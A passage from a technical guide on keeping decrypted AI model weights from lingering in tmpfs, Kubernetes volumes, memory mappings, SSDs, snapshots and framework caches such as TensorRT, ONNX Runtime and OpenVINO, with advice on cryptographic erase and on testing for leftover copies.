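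The gap was much smaller in larger workloads, because the programs also had computing to do. Compressing about 10 GB of video clips took about 6% less time than with LUKS, and decompressing them took about 20% less. Database tests improved by 10% to 25% in most mixes of reading and writing, and by about 45% when the database only read. The overall average improvement was about 20%.

Brescia and colleagues did not test model loading, and their results probably overstate how much tmpfs would help with it. A server reads a few very large files, mostly in long stretches rather than 4 kB at a time. In their extra tests, the advantage of tmpfs shrank as they raised the block size from 4 kB to 1 MB. Their VMs also had only 32 GiB of memory, too little to hold the example model's 61 GiB folder.

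Sommer and colleagues loaded a 105 GB training checkpoint of the language model Llama 3 8B into an SEV-SNP VM from three storage systems: plain ext4, an encrypted layer called Rollbaccine that also detects old data replayed by the host, and CVM-Store's own encrypted file system. All three loaded it at around 11.5 GB per second, with a difference of only about 2%. In a separate test, though, a single thread reading large files reached only 30% of the SSD's bandwidth from ext4 and 19% from Rollbaccine. The choice of storage would therefore affect loading speed more on a server that reads its weight files one after another than on one that reads several at once.

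Tmpfs is more useful when the disk is slow. In the earlier timeline, with storage at 1 GB per second, the server needed 66 seconds to read the decrypted files back. Reading them from tmpfs would probably take a few seconds, so a complete plaintext copy would also exist for much less time. Tmpfs would not shorten the 66 seconds the guest needs to read the ciphertext from the disk.

### How much memory the 61 GiB model needs

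Tmpfs keeps files in memory instead of on disk, and a large model can need several times its own size in memory. Memory use is highest when the guest downloads the ciphertext into tmpfs, decrypts it to a second set of files there, and then reads those files into separate buffers in the server.

| Moment | Ciphertext | Decrypted files | Server's buffers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download complete | 61 GiB | 0 | 0 | 61 GiB |
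| Decryption complete | 61 GiB | 61 GiB | 0 | 122 GiB |
| Model loaded, nothing deleted | 61 GiB | 61 GiB | 61 GiB | 183 GiB |
| Ciphertext deleted | 0 | 61 GiB | 61 GiB | 122 GiB |
| Decrypted files deleted | 0 | 0 | 61 GiB | 61 GiB |
| Weights on the GPU, buffers released | 0 | 0 | 0 | About 0 |

These figures exclude the operating system and the server's other memory. If the guest deletes the ciphertext before the server starts loading, peak memory use falls from 183 to 122 GiB.

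Peak memory use can fall further. If the ciphertext stays on disk and the program decrypts it in small pieces, the ciphertext takes up almost no memory that the kernel cannot reclaim. If the server also moves each of the 17 weight files to the GPU before reading the next, its buffers need to hold only one file at a time, about 3.6 GiB. The peak is then about 65 GiB, nearly all of it the decrypted files. A server that maps the files into memory can use the tmpfs pages directly and needs no second copy in CPU memory, but the mapping affects when the files can be removed from memory.

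By default, tmpfs can use at most half the machine's memory, so storing the decrypted files alone requires a machine with 122 GiB, and storing the ciphertext as well requires 244 GiB. Brescia and colleagues warn that if an operator raises the limit too far and memory runs short, tmpfs and the programs in the VM compete for what remains.

Kubernetes counts files that a container writes to a memory-backed emptyDir towards that container's memory limit. An init container that decrypts Qwen3-32B into such a volume therefore needs a limit above 61 GiB, even if the decryption program itself uses a few hundred megabytes. With a 2 GiB limit, the kernel would kill it early in the job.

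According to Kubernetes' *V1EmptyDirVolumeSource*, the files can take up at most the volume's own size limit or the sum of the memory limits of all the pod's containers, whichever is smaller. Kubernetes' *KEP-6030*, a design proposal for resizing such volumes, explains that tmpfs use also counts towards the pod's total memory use. If the volume fills up to the pod's limit, the programs have no memory left and the kernel kills containers. A pod for the example model needs 61 GiB for the volume plus whatever the server uses while loading. Deleting the decrypted files after loading frees the 61 GiB, which gives the operator a practical reason to delete them as well as a security one.

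### NVIDIA's rule for temporary files

NVIDIA's reference architecture requires that temporary readable artifacts "stay inside confidential guest temporary storage and are cleaned up at shutdown". The guest may write plaintext weights to its own encrypted storage only when policy allows, and never in a form that the host can read. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* applies the same rule to confidential pods. Either tmpfs without swap or a disk encrypted with a throwaway key would satisfy the rule.

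The rule protects the decrypted files well against the host operator but much less against an intruder in the guest, because a server can run for months between shutdowns and the decrypted folder may be there the whole time. Someone who exploits a file-reading bug in the server ten weeks after startup can still read the complete model. The server no longer needs the files by then, unless it maps them into memory or expects to restart from them.

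As with Kura, a crash or a forced stop can also prevent the cleanup. This makes little difference with tmpfs or a throwaway key, since the data becomes unreadable when the VM's memory is gone. On an encrypted disk with a lasting key, however, the files remain, and the next VM to receive the key can read them. If the owner has approved a new guest image in the meantime, a VM running that image can read the decrypted model left by the old one, possibly without having any code to look for it.

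Deleting the files after every load and again at startup, as suggested earlier for Kura, would narrow both gaps. Cleanup at shutdown would then only need to remove any files those deletions missed.

### Volumes shared with the host or other pods

Shared volumes undo much of the isolation described so far. *An overview of confidential containers on OpenShift bare metal* (Banerjee, Milleri and colleagues, 2026) explains that Confidential Containers gives each pod its own confidential VM. The VM protects its memory, but it does not protect a decrypted file on a volume mounted from outside the VM.

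Kubernetes offers several such volumes:

- A hostPath volume gives a pod access to a folder on the machine it runs on. Plaintext there is an ordinary host file, and it remains after Kubernetes removes the pod. Kubernetes advises against hostPath where there is an alternative, partly because such a mount can expose credentials and help an attacker reach other parts of the cluster. A pod that can mount the folder where kubelet keeps pod volumes may also be able to read another pod's decrypted model.
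- A local persistent volume is a disk, partition or folder on one machine, which Kubernetes tracks as a resource. It outlives the pod, and unless the operator runs a separate provisioning program, someone has to clean it up by hand.
- An NFS volume is on a file server, and many pods can mount it at once. Decrypted files there are readable by the file server's administrator as well, and they may cross the network unencrypted each time a server loads them.

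Disk, tmpfs and shared volumes store whatever a program writes to them. They are suitable for weights that the owner has encrypted, but if someone decrypts the weights onto one of them, anyone who can read that volume can read the decrypted file.

Virtio-fs can expose decrypted files to the host of a confidential VM, because it makes a folder on the host appear as a file system in the guest. Kata Containers, the software that Confidential Containers builds on, can use it to pass files into a pod's VM. The guest sees an ordinary folder, so a decryption program has no obvious sign that it is writing to the host. Early release notes from Confidential Containers warned that the guest software didn't validate mount requests, and that a malicious host might mount a shared file system into the VM. A guest should therefore refuse mounts that its policy doesn't list, and the decryption program should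 check the file system type before it writes.

Bombo's talk lists Confidential Containers' final design for storage that must outlast the pod as undecided, though the design for temporary data was more settled by then. The mount guide now describes persistent encrypted volumes whose key can come from the project's key broker service. A decrypted model rarely needs a persistent volume, because the guest can always decrypt the ciphertext again.

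### Model downloads and node caches

Serving platforms often copy a model from remote storage to the machine before the server starts. The local copy is plaintext when only the storage service encrypted the model, and ciphertext when the owner encrypted it.

KServe, a model-serving platform for Kubernetes, uses an init container called the storage initializer to download the model to a volume that the server also mounts. If the owner has encrypted the model, the volume holds ciphertext until another step decrypts it. If an operator adds that step to the storage initializer, the plaintext goes on the same volume, which on an ordinary machine is likely to be a disk-backed emptyDir.

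KServe can also keep a local model cache on selected machines, so that new servers start without another download. The cache is designed to outlive individual pods. Caching ciphertext is harmless and saves a lot of time, because the guest only has to repeat the decryption. But if the cache holds plaintext, every machine in the group has a lasting copy of the model, and nobody will treat it as leftover data because it is where it is supposed to be.

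Kubernetes' image volumes have a similar effect. They let a pod mount a container image or other packaged files as a read-only folder, and kubelet can reuse an image already on the machine. A model packaged this way is therefore on the host's disk before the pod mounts it, so the owner has to encrypt the weights inside the package to keep them from the host operator.

Mountpoint for Amazon S3 presents a storage bucket as a local folder, and an operator can give it a cache directory for fetched objects. If only S3 encrypted the weights, the cache contains them in readable form, possibly on a disk that other programs can read or that a backup includes. Weights the owner encrypted before upload stay encrypted in the cache. The operator should restrict the directory to the account that runs Mountpoint and check what is left there after a crash.

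A defender can usually tell whether a cache holds plaintext or encrypted weights by opening one of its weight files. A plaintext safetensors file has readable tensor names near the start, while an encrypted one looks random apart from any header added by the encryption format. If the cache splits files into blocks, the defender has to search a little more, because only the first block of each file contains the names.

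## Memory mapping and deletion: when the file is really gone

Deleting a decrypted model removes its files' names from a folder, but the weights can remain readable for much longer. The server may still be using the files, and storage often keeps old data after every program has stopped using it.

### How a server maps a weight file

A program can copy a file into its own buffers, or it can map the file so that the contents appear at a range of addresses in its memory. For one of Qwen3-32B's 3.9 GB weight files, mapping works like this:

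1. The server opens the file and asks the kernel for a mapping. The kernel sets aside a range of addresses but normally reads no weights yet. The server can then close the file, because according to Linux man-pages' *mmap(2)* closing it does not end the mapping.
2. The server tries to read a weight at one of the addresses. No memory stands behind that address yet, so the processor pauses the server and hands control to the kernel.
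3. The kernel looks for that part of the file in the page cache. If it isn't there, the kernel reads it from storage in pages, usually of 4 KiB, and often fetches the following pages too.
4. The kernel connects the cached page to the address and the server continues. Later reads of the same page are ordinary memory reads.
5. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview*, the kernel can discard the page at any time, because the data also exists on the disk.
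6. If the server needs the weight again, the kernel reads the page from the file again.

Because of step 6, the file's data must remain available for as long as the mapping exists. A server that computes from the mapping may need to re-read a page months after the server started. If the file is on a dm-crypt volume, the kernel also needs the volume's key for each of those reads.

Mapping suits weight files because a safetensors loader that reads only particular tensors brings little else into memory. Several processes on one machine can also share the same cached pages. The open-source program llama.cpp, which runs models on CPUs and GPUs, benefits even more because it can compute from the mapping without first copying the weights.

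According to a 2026 edition of Debian's llama.cpp manual, the program maps model files into memory by default and loads them more slowly without mapping. It can also lock the model in memory, which prevents the re-reads but doesn't release the file. A newer edition lists the separate switches for mapping, locking and direct I/O as deprecated in favour of a single load-mode setting, so operators should check what their installed version does.

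### Deleting a file that is still in use

Linux keeps a file's name separate from its data. According to Linux man-pages' *unlink(2)*, deleting a name frees the data only if the file has no other name and no process has it open. Deleting a symbolic link removes the link and leaves the file it points to.

A memory mapping keeps a deleted file's data in place, just as an open file does. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, used to mention only open files in its rule for when the space is freed. *unlink() text needs updating to account for mmap()* (Clare, 2020) proposed a correction, which the standard's maintainers accepted. Under the corrected rule, the space becomes free only when no process has the file open or mapped.

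A deleted file that the server still uses no longer appears in its folder, so an ordinary backup tool won't copy it. Root can still reach it through /proc, where the kernel lists the files each process is using, and other programs running under the server's account often can too. Deletion therefore prevents accidental copying much better than it stops an intruder.

On an NFS volume, the client cannot rely on the file server to keep a file that no longer has a name. If a program deletes a file that is still open on the same machine, the client therefore renames it to a hidden name on the file server and deletes it after the last use. A crash before then leaves the plaintext on the file server under that hidden name. If a different machine deletes the file, the model server may lose access to weights it still needs. The Linux manual warns that NFS can make files disappear while programs are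 using them.

### What "removed after loading" means

A manual may promise, as Eclipse Kura's does, that the software removes the decrypted model after loading. What that achieves depends on the loader.

| What the loader does | Effect of deleting the files after loading | When the space becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| Copies all weights to the GPU, then closes and unmaps the files | Removes the names and releases the data | Immediately |
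| Copies all weights to the GPU but keeps the mapping | Removes only the names | When the mapping ends, often at server exit |
| Computes from the mapping | Removes only the names | When the mapping ends, often at server exit |

A loader can keep a model file mapped even after all the weights are on the GPU. Lin (2026) describes this problem in *fix: auto-disable mmap when all layers offloaded to GPU*, a proposed patch for llama.cpp's Python interface. The entire file stayed mapped and kept occupying memory until the process exited. With mapping off, llama.cpp used a temporary buffer and freed it after the upload.

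Files in tmpfs are stored in memory, so deleting the 61 GiB of decrypted files frees no memory while the server keeps them mapped. If the operator sized the machine expecting deletion to free that memory, the kernel may start killing programs.

Some clean-up scripts overwrite a file or cut its length to zero before deleting it. If a server still has the file mapped when it is cut, a read beyond the new end triggers an error signal that normally kills the server. Overwriting can replace weights the server is still using with zeros or random data, and the server might then keep answering requests with a damaged model. The script should wait until the file is no longer mapped.

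Operators can easily check a loader by listing the server's open files and memory mappings after the model has loaded and the weight files have been deleted. Linux marks deleted files in these lists as "(deleted)". If weight files still appear, their data still exists. Operators need to repeat the check for each server process, because a helper process may hold a file that the main one has closed.

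### What an SSD keeps after deletion

Once nothing refers to a file, the file system marks its blocks as free. It normally leaves their contents in place until it reuses the space, which could take a long time on a nearly empty disk.

On a hard drive, overwriting the file before deleting it generally destroys its contents, because the new data lands on top of the old. The flash memory in a solid-state drive (SSD), however, cannot rewrite a page in place, and it can erase only whole blocks, each containing many pages. The drive's controller therefore writes the new data somewhere else and updates an internal map. The old data stays in the flash until the controller erases the block that holds it.

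In 2011, Wei, Grupp and colleagues, in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, measured how much data remained on drives after erasure. They filled the drives with a recognisable 88-byte pattern, repeated five times in each 512-byte sector and numbered to show which write had produced it. They then applied an erasure method, took each drive apart, and read the flash chips directly with custom hardware that cost about $1,000, though a simpler version would have cost as little as $200.

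None of the methods for erasing a single file worked reliably. The researchers created 1 GB files and tried to erase them with ordinary deletion and various overwriting procedures, most of them from government standards. On SSDs, ordinary deletion left between 4% and 91% of a file. The overwriting procedures left between about 4% and 76% in their worst runs, depending on the procedure. These figures are lower bounds, because several methods were tested on the same drive and a later one could destroy data that an earlier one had missed. Overwriting the drive's free space 100 times also failed, leaving 79% to 87% of the deleted data on the SSD they tested.

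Erasing a whole drive was more reliable, but the result still needed checking. Of the 12 drives, eight reported support for the standard erase command. One of these encrypted its data, so the researchers could not verify the result, and only four of the other seven erased reliably. One drive reported success even though all its data was intact. Overwriting the entire drive twice was usually enough, but on one drive about 1 GB remained after 20 passes.

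Wei and colleagues also designed a remedy in which the controller turns the remaining 1s in an old page into 0s. It caused no errors on chips that store one bit per cell. On denser chips it always corrupted one other page, so the controller would first have to move that page's data. They tested the remedy in a simulated drive, and an operator would need new firmware to add it to a real one.

The percentages come from very old drives, so they are a poor guide to how much a current drive would keep, though the mechanism has not changed. Unlike passwords and documents, weights are worth little in small pieces. If 4% of Qwen3-32B survives, a thief gets 2.6 GB of scattered fragments and almost certainly no working model. If 91% survives, as in the worst case for ordinary deletion, the thief gets about 60 GB, and a skilled thief might be able to repair the model with further training.

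TRIM, a command that tells an SSD which blocks the file system no longer needs, helps with part of this. Many current drives return zeros for trimmed blocks, so a normal read of those blocks finds no data. But Linux systems often send the command only once a week, the drive's firmware controls when the flash is erased, and a virtual disk may not pass the command on. Wei and colleagues concluded that TRIM had no reliable effect on data security.

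Later guidance has largely moved away from overwriting as a way to erase individual files. In its July 2025 draft, NIST, the US standards institute, advised against multi-pass overwriting and warned that overwriting cannot reach all the spare cells in flash storage. NIST preferred erasing a whole device over erasing part of it, partly because a drive's own erase commands normally cover the whole drive. For cloud and other virtual storage, where customers cannot reach the physical drive, it suggested that discarding an encryption key may be the only workable method.

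The final version of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) refers readers to IEEE 2883 or another approved standard for most techniques, and gives detailed advice only on erasing data by destroying its encryption key. The storage industry has not yet settled the details for cloud disks. SNIA's *Storage Security Shake Up* lists an IEEE guide to cloud and virtual storage as still under development.

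### Snapshots, container layers and backups

Recovering fragments from flash chips takes physical access and some skill. Snapshots are probably the bigger risk for most operators, because a snapshot can hold a complete decrypted folder and anyone with permission can mount it.

File systems such as Btrfs and ZFS make a snapshot by keeping the existing blocks and writing later changes elsewhere. If the snapshot includes a decrypted model, deleting the model removes it only from the live file system. Overwriting the file first doesn't erase the snapshot's copy, because the new data goes to new blocks.

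In the earlier timeline, a complete plaintext copy existed for about 65 seconds per start. With hourly snapshots, a start at a random time has a 1.8% chance of leaving a complete copy in one of them. After 50 such starts, the chance that at least one snapshot contains the full model is about 60%. Excluding the decrypted folder from snapshots, or putting it on a volume without snapshots, easily removes this risk.

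A snapshot of a whole virtual disk can still contain the weights hours after the file was deleted, because it copies blocks and may include those that the file system has marked as free. The same is true of a disk image that an administrator makes to investigate a crash.

Journals, which record changes so that the file system can recover after a crash, usually matter less. By default, the common Linux file system ext4 records only information about files in its journal, such as names and sizes, but it has a mode that also records their contents. Even then, the journal would hold at most some recent fragments of a large model, because it is much smaller than the model and the file system constantly reuses it.

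Container images consist of layers, and deleting a file in a later layer only hides the copy in the earlier one. If one build step decrypts the model and a later step deletes the decrypted file, everyone who downloads the image also downloads that file. A running container writes to its own layer, which remains after the container stops, until someone removes the container.

Once a backup tool has copied the decrypted folder, changing or deleting the original does not affect the copy. The operator has to find the backup and delete it separately, perhaps from several backup generations and an off-site store.

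### Erasing a scratch disk by discarding its key

If the decrypted files were stored only on an encrypted scratch disk, the operator can make all their remains unreadable by destroying the disk's key. NIST calls this cryptographic erase. It takes a fraction of a second, while overwriting 65.5 GB at 1 GB per second takes over a minute. It also makes old flash pages and block snapshots unreadable, because they contain only ciphertext.

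The July 2025 draft from NIST attaches conditions to the method. For a scratch disk they come down to the following:

- The encryption must be in place before any plaintext reaches the disk. Encrypting a disk that already held decrypted weights does not reliably remove the old data.
- Every copy of the key must go, including backups and copies in a key service. A random key that has never left memory makes this much easier, but a memory snapshot, a hibernation file or unencrypted swap could still have captured it.
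- If another key protects the disk key, destroying that outer key can be enough, provided no copy of either survives elsewhere. The LUKS format stores a protected copy of the disk key on the disk itself, so an operator who sets up LUKS with a password from a configuration file has not created a throwaway key.
- The plaintext must not have left the disk. A backup tool that read the files through the mounted file system made readable copies, and the key has no bearing on them.

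Some SSDs encrypt all their data and offer a command that discards the key. Wei and colleagues were sceptical of this approach because the owner has to trust the controller to erase the key properly and cannot confirm it by dismantling the drive. In its draft, NIST warns that software encryption often leaves keys in files or other readable places. A dm-crypt volume with a random key avoids both problems if the operator also keeps the key out of swap and memory snapshots.

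While a server keeps the weight files mapped, the operator can't erase them by discarding the volume's encryption key, because the kernel still needs it. If the loader closes its files, the operator can unmount the volume and discard the key a few seconds after loading, and the server can run for months without it.

When the last reference to a tmpfs file is gone, the kernel returns the file's pages to the pool of free memory, normally with the weights still in them. Tmpfs has no encryption key of its own that could be discarded to make the weights unreadable. The kernel clears a page before giving it to another ordinary program, so that program can't read the weights. But an intruder who controls the guest's kernel can read them, as can anyone with a memory snapshot of an ordinary VM. The Linux boot option `init_on_free` clears pages as soon as the kernel frees them, but slows the system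 somewhat.

In a confidential VM, memory encryption also covers those free pages. On an ordinary machine, switching off the power clears the memory, but not instantly, and researchers have recovered data from memory chips shortly after power-off. If the kernel had moved part of the tmpfs file to swap, deleting the file leaves the old data there until something overwrites it.

### When the cleanup never runs

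Clean-up code inside the server can delete the files as soon as the server has finished with them, but it doesn't run after a forced kill, as with Kura. The kernel then closes the files and ends the mappings, which frees files whose names have already been deleted but leaves named files in place.

This gives operators a reason to delete the names as early as they can. Once the server has opened or mapped every file, a separate program can delete the names while loading continues, provided the server won't open the files by name again. If the server then crashes before loading finishes, the data is released automatically. If a loader opens its 17 files one after another, the program can delete each file's name once that file is open, but it can't delete the whole folder until the last one is.

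Out-of-memory kills tend to happen during loading, when memory use peaks (at up to 183 GiB in the earlier example) and the decrypted folder is complete. In Kubernetes, the folder is still in its emptyDir when the next attempt starts.

If a whole machine fails, Kubernetes can start a replacement pod on another machine. That pod decrypts another copy of the weights, while the old copy remains on a disk that no running software can reach. If the failed machine comes back, kubelet should eventually remove the old pod's folder. If a technician instead returns the drive under warranty, it leaves with the folder still on it. NIST's draft treats a drive exchanged under warranty, with no return expected, as outside the organisation's control.

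A complete copy of a decrypted model can also remain on a persistent volume that no application uses. Kubernetes keeps volumes with the reclaim policy "Retain" after the application has released them, to prevent accidental data loss, and few people will think to inspect them.

If the platform controls how long storage lasts, it can remove files after many failures that the server's own code cannot handle. One good arrangement is a tmpfs mounted only in the server's private mount namespace. When the last process using that namespace exits, for whatever reason, the kernel removes the tmpfs and its files. Kubernetes can also remove an emptyDir without the server's help, but on a disk this has the same limits as ordinary deletion.

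Platform cleanup happens as late as the shutdown cleanup in NVIDIA's rule, so the server or its manager should still delete the files right after loading. In case that deletion fails, the best places for the files are tmpfs without swap and a disk with a throwaway key. Of the arrangements here, only these two protect the drive of a machine that loses power and never restarts, because neither needs anyone to run a command afterwards.

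### Testing for residue

An operator can test most of this directly, preferably using a dummy model with the same file layout as the real one but random weights, so that the tests leave nothing valuable behind.

The easiest test is to list everything that programs write while the server starts. An audit or tracing tool can record each file that any process creates, renames or opens for writing, from when the key arrives until the server answers its first request. The operator then has to account for every large file, and for groups of small files that together approach the size of the model. The caches should be empty before the test, or the server may reuse an old copy and write nothing.

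A tool that records only write calls can miss data stored through a shared memory mapping, because the program changes its own memory and the kernel updates the file. For example, in an early llama.cpp experiment, Justine (2023) replaced the program's memory allocator with one that used a shared mapping of a 100 GiB file called magic.dat, so the loaded model ended up in that file. Recording which files the program opens would catch this, but a trace inside a virtual machine still cannot show all of the kernel's swapping or any copying on the host.

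Searching storage for known bytes can find copies that the trace missed. The operator can adapt the numbered patterns used by Wei and colleagues, putting a distinctive marker in every 4 KiB of the dummy weights, with a different number for each test start. After the server loads the model and the cleanup finishes, the operator searches the raw disk, swap space and any snapshots. Searching only through the file system would miss deleted files. If the scratch disk is encrypted, a search of the underlying device should find nothing.

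A search that finds no markers does not prove that the weights are gone. It can miss compressed or encrypted copies, in which the markers are hidden, and quantized copies, whose bytes differ from the original's. It also cannot reach an SSD's spare flash, which Wei and colleagues could read only by dismantling the drives, or the copies that a cloud provider keeps of a virtual disk. The search can also produce false alarms, because the search tool's own logs may contain the marker.

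The last test extends the one suggested for Kura. The operator kills the server at each stage of startup, because each stage can fail differently. After each kill, the operator searches the raw disk as well as the folders, and checks whether a restart removes the old files or adds another set.

A forced kill doesn't produce a core dump, the file in which Linux may save a crashing program's memory, so a second run should crash the server with a signal that does. It also doesn't simulate a power failure, because the kernel keeps running and can still write cached data to the disk. To test that case, the operator has to cut the power to a test machine or force off a virtual one, then examine the disk from another system before the usual start-up cleanup runs.

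## Framework caches and converted or quantized copies

A program that never writes a decrypted model file can still leave readable weights on disk. A developer raised this problem in December 2024 on the GitHub page for TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for tuning a model to a particular GPU (MickaMickaMicka, 2024, *Engine cache and model security*). The developer's application kept its models encrypted and loaded them from memory so that other people with access to the machine couldn't get them. The developer had also turned on a cache that saved the tuned model to make later starts faster, and asked what it contained. A project collaborator replied that the saved file includes the weights by default, and that the application no longer needs the original model once the file exists.

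The saved file is a derived copy, meaning a converted, compiled or otherwise rewritten version that still contains weights. Deleting the original leaves this copy in place, and withdrawing the model key doesn't protect it because the copy can be read without the key.

### Download caches

Hugging Face's software keeps the files it downloads. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* gives the default folder as `~/.cache/huggingface/hub` and lists the Transformers library, the vLLM inference server and llama.cpp among the programs that use the same layout. A program can therefore normally read files downloaded by any other program under the same account.

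As with the node caches described earlier, the files are ciphertext only if the owner encrypted them before uploading. Making the repository private doesn't change this, because the site's privacy settings only control who can download the files.

The software puts the weights in a subfolder called `blobs`, where each large file has a 64-character name derived from its contents and no file extension. A second subfolder, `snapshots`, contains links to these files under their usual names, many ending in `.safetensors`. A clean-up script that deletes files by extension may remove only the links and leave all the weights in `blobs`. On Windows machines that don't support such links, the weights go directly into `snapshots`, sometimes in several copies.

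Files stay in this cache until someone removes them. According to Hugging Face's *Understand caching*, the software also keeps the old version when it downloads a new one. If an owner updated all 17 weight files of a model like Qwen3-32B, the cache would grow from 65.5 GB to 131 GB and contain two working models. The command `hf cache ls` lists its contents with sizes and dates of last use. The software also tags the folder so that backup tools will skip it, but this only works if the operator's backup tool respects the tag.

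Hugging Face's transfer system, Xet, can keep a second cache in `~/.cache/huggingface/xet`. It stores pieces of files of about 64 KB each, up to a limit of 10 GB, which could hold about 15% of the example model or all of a smaller one. Version 1.2.0 of the hf_xet package turned this chunk cache off by default. Upgrading may not delete previously stored pieces, so the folder is worth checking on machines that have been in use for a while. The neighbouring shard cache only records which pieces make up which files.

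Operators can easily move one cache and forget the other, because `HF_HUB_CACHE` moves only the main cache. Source code on docs.rs shows that `HF_XET_CACHE` sets the location of the Xet cache, or `HF_HOME` does if `HF_XET_CACHE` is unset. Setting `HF_HOME` to a folder on an encrypted disk moves both caches, unless a more specific setting points either one elsewhere.

### TensorRT engines

TensorRT takes a trained model, merges some of its operations, chooses fast GPU code for the rest, and produces an "engine". An application usually saves the engine to a file of its choosing, because rebuilding it can take minutes. The file stays there until someone deletes it.

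An engine only works with the settings it was built for, including the numerical precision and the GPU version. This does little to stop a thief who only wants to use the model, since anyone can buy or rent a matching GPU and run the engine without reverse-engineering it. NVIDIA warns in its *Cybersecurity Disclosures* for TensorRT-RTX, the edition for consumer PCs, that somebody may also be able to reverse-engineer the original model from the engine file, even if the developer had encrypted the original.

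The developer can encrypt the engine file too. On NVIDIA's developer forum, a reply in RayZhang's thread *How to add the encryption and decryption model part of the program* suggests changing the function that loads the engine so that it decrypts the file first. This is sound advice if the function decrypts into memory. The reply also gives adding a watermark as an example of encryption, but a watermark doesn't stop anyone from reading the weights.

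### Engines without weights

Since version 10, TensorRT can also build weight-stripped engines, which contain the GPU code but almost none of the weights. NVIDIA introduced them to make downloads smaller. The sizes in NVIDIA's *Maximum Performance and Minimum Footprint for AI Apps* give an idea of how much the process removes:

| Model | Full engine | Weight-stripped engine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 16-bit | 12,856 MB | 4 MB |
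| Llama 2 7B, 8-bit | 6,684 MB | 42 MB |
| Llama 2 70B, 8-bit, split across two GPUs | 66,342 MB | 61 MB |

The small file still contains the weights that TensorRT needed for its optimizations. In version 10.0, developers couldn't choose which weights it kept. NVIDIA's *Refitting an Engine* now describes an option to mark individual weights as replaceable, which gives developers more control over what TensorRT strips out. A few megabytes of leftover weights are almost certainly useless as a model, but they could matter if the owner considers a particular part of the model secret.

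The documented procedure has a step that undoes the protection:

1. The developer builds the engine with the real weights, and TensorRT leaves most of them out of the saved file.
2. The developer ships the small file.
3. When the application first runs, it puts the weights back into the engine, which NVIDIA calls refitting.
4. The application saves the complete engine, weights included, so that it can skip the refit next time.

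An application that needs to keep its weights secret should leave out step 4 and refit the engine at every start, which NVIDIA says takes seconds. It should also load the weights from memory in step 3. One of NVIDIA's examples instead refits the engine from a file in ONNX, an open format for exchanging models between frameworks. To follow that example with an encrypted model, a developer would have to write a decrypted ONNX file.

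NVIDIA's article is inconsistent about `kEXCLUDE_WEIGHTS`, the flag that controls step 4. Its text says that setting the flag saves the full engine, but its code clears the flag to do so. The manual's code also clears the flag, and the flag's name suggests that this is correct. Developers can check the size of the saved file, because a full engine is hundreds or thousands of times larger than one without weights.

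### ONNX Runtime's engine cache

Many applications use TensorRT through ONNX Runtime, an open-source program that runs models in the ONNX format. MickaMickaMicka used TensorRT this way. The engine cache is off by default, but the sample code in ONNX Runtime's *TensorRT Execution Provider* strongly recommends turning it on. With the cache on, ONNX Runtime saves an `.engine` file the first time it builds an engine, and replaces it if the application later uses input sizes outside the range the engine supports.

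By default, the files go into the application's working directory, according to a copy of the program's header file published by the graphics software company SideFX. That directory could be a source folder, a shared drive, or a folder the operator backs up every night. The operator can set `trt_engine_cache_path` to a safer location.

The ONNX Runtime guide tells users to delete old engine files themselves when they change the model or move to another version of ONNX Runtime or TensorRT. Old engines left on disk may not load in the new software, but they still contain the weights, and anyone who has the files can install the old software to load them.

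The C++ sample in the guide has two more problems for anyone protecting a model. It lists 12 option names but 13 values, so the cache path receives "1" instead of the intended folder. It also turns on a debugging option that writes parts of the model to disk in ONNX format. The guide doesn't specify whether these files include weights, but ONNX files normally do, so the option should stay off in production.

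Another option, `trt_dump_ep_context_model`, produces an ONNX file that stands in for the original model. ONNX Runtime can make this file point to the saved engine or embed the whole engine in it. If the engine is embedded, a file that looks like an ordinary model description can contain all the weights, and a search limited to `.engine` files will miss it.

ONNX Runtime has some support for encryption. Its reference lists a setting that enables engine decryption and another for the location of a decryption library, although the guide's list of options omits both. The feature is off by default and needs a separate library, so its strength depends on that library and on where it keeps the key. Before relying on it, a developer should run a dummy model and check that the files ONNX Runtime writes are ciphertext, because a feature that only decrypts engines prepared elsewhere wouldn't protect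 a cache created on the machine.

ONNX Runtime's support for TensorRT-RTX takes a better approach by always using a weight-stripped engine in the saved model, as described in ONNX Runtime's *[NV TensorRT RTX EP] enable weight stripped engines with EP Context*. The application can pass the weights from memory, which the developers recommend, or leave the original `model.onnx` in the same folder. With the first method, the application can decrypt the weights in memory at each start and never store them in readable form.

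Other hardware makers have similar caches. AMD's *Model Deployment*, for its Ryzen AI chips, lists an encryption key option for compiled models, with no key set by default. It also describes an environment variable that makes the software ignore the cache and recompile the model. This setting doesn't delete the files saved by earlier runs, so the operator still has to remove them.

### OpenVINO's model cache

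OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models, writes a cache only when the application sets `cache_dir`, which has no default. According to OpenVINO's *Model Caching Overview*, the software exports the compiled model on the first run, as a `.blob` file for CPUs or a `.cl_cache` file for GPUs. If a device doesn't support exporting, OpenVINO continues without a cache and reports no error.

OpenVINO can also load a model that the application has decrypted in memory. If `cache_dir` is set, the application may write the same weights to disk a few seconds later.

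Developers can prevent this by leaving `cache_dir` unset, or they can supply functions, called callbacks, that encrypt the cache when OpenVINO writes it and decrypt it when OpenVINO reads it. What the callbacks protect depends on the device and on a setting called `CacheMode`:

| Device and mode | Weights in the cache | What the callbacks encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | Yes | The cached model |
| GPU, `OPTIMIZE_SPEED` | Yes | The weights |
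| GPU, `OPTIMIZE_SIZE` | Only some that compilation changed | The model's structure, but not weights |
| Other devices | Depends on the device | Nothing |

The `OPTIMIZE_SIZE` mode leaves most weights out of the cache and reads them from the original model file. This reduces the number of copies, but the application needs the original file on later starts, which gives the developer a reason to keep that file even if it is decrypted. The mode works only on GPUs and with OpenVINO's own model format.

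The 2025 edition of OpenVINO's *Model Caching Overview* described the GPU settings differently and tied full encryption to `OPTIMIZE_SIZE`. A developer who follows those instructions with a newer version may therefore encrypt the model's structure but leave some of its weights readable.

The sample callbacks in the documentation are not secure enough for a real product. The Python sample uses base64, a text encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. The C++ sample combines the data with a repeating 12-byte key that appears in the source code. Even with a secret key, this method is easy to break, because an attacker can work out the key from predictable parts of the model file. The callbacks should use authenticated encryption such as AES-GCM, with a key from the same key service that supplies the model's key.

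According to OpenVINO, encrypting the weights on a GPU takes extra disk space equal to their size, and decrypting them may use more memory. For many applications, it's simpler to skip the cache and accept slower starts.

### Caches that contain only code

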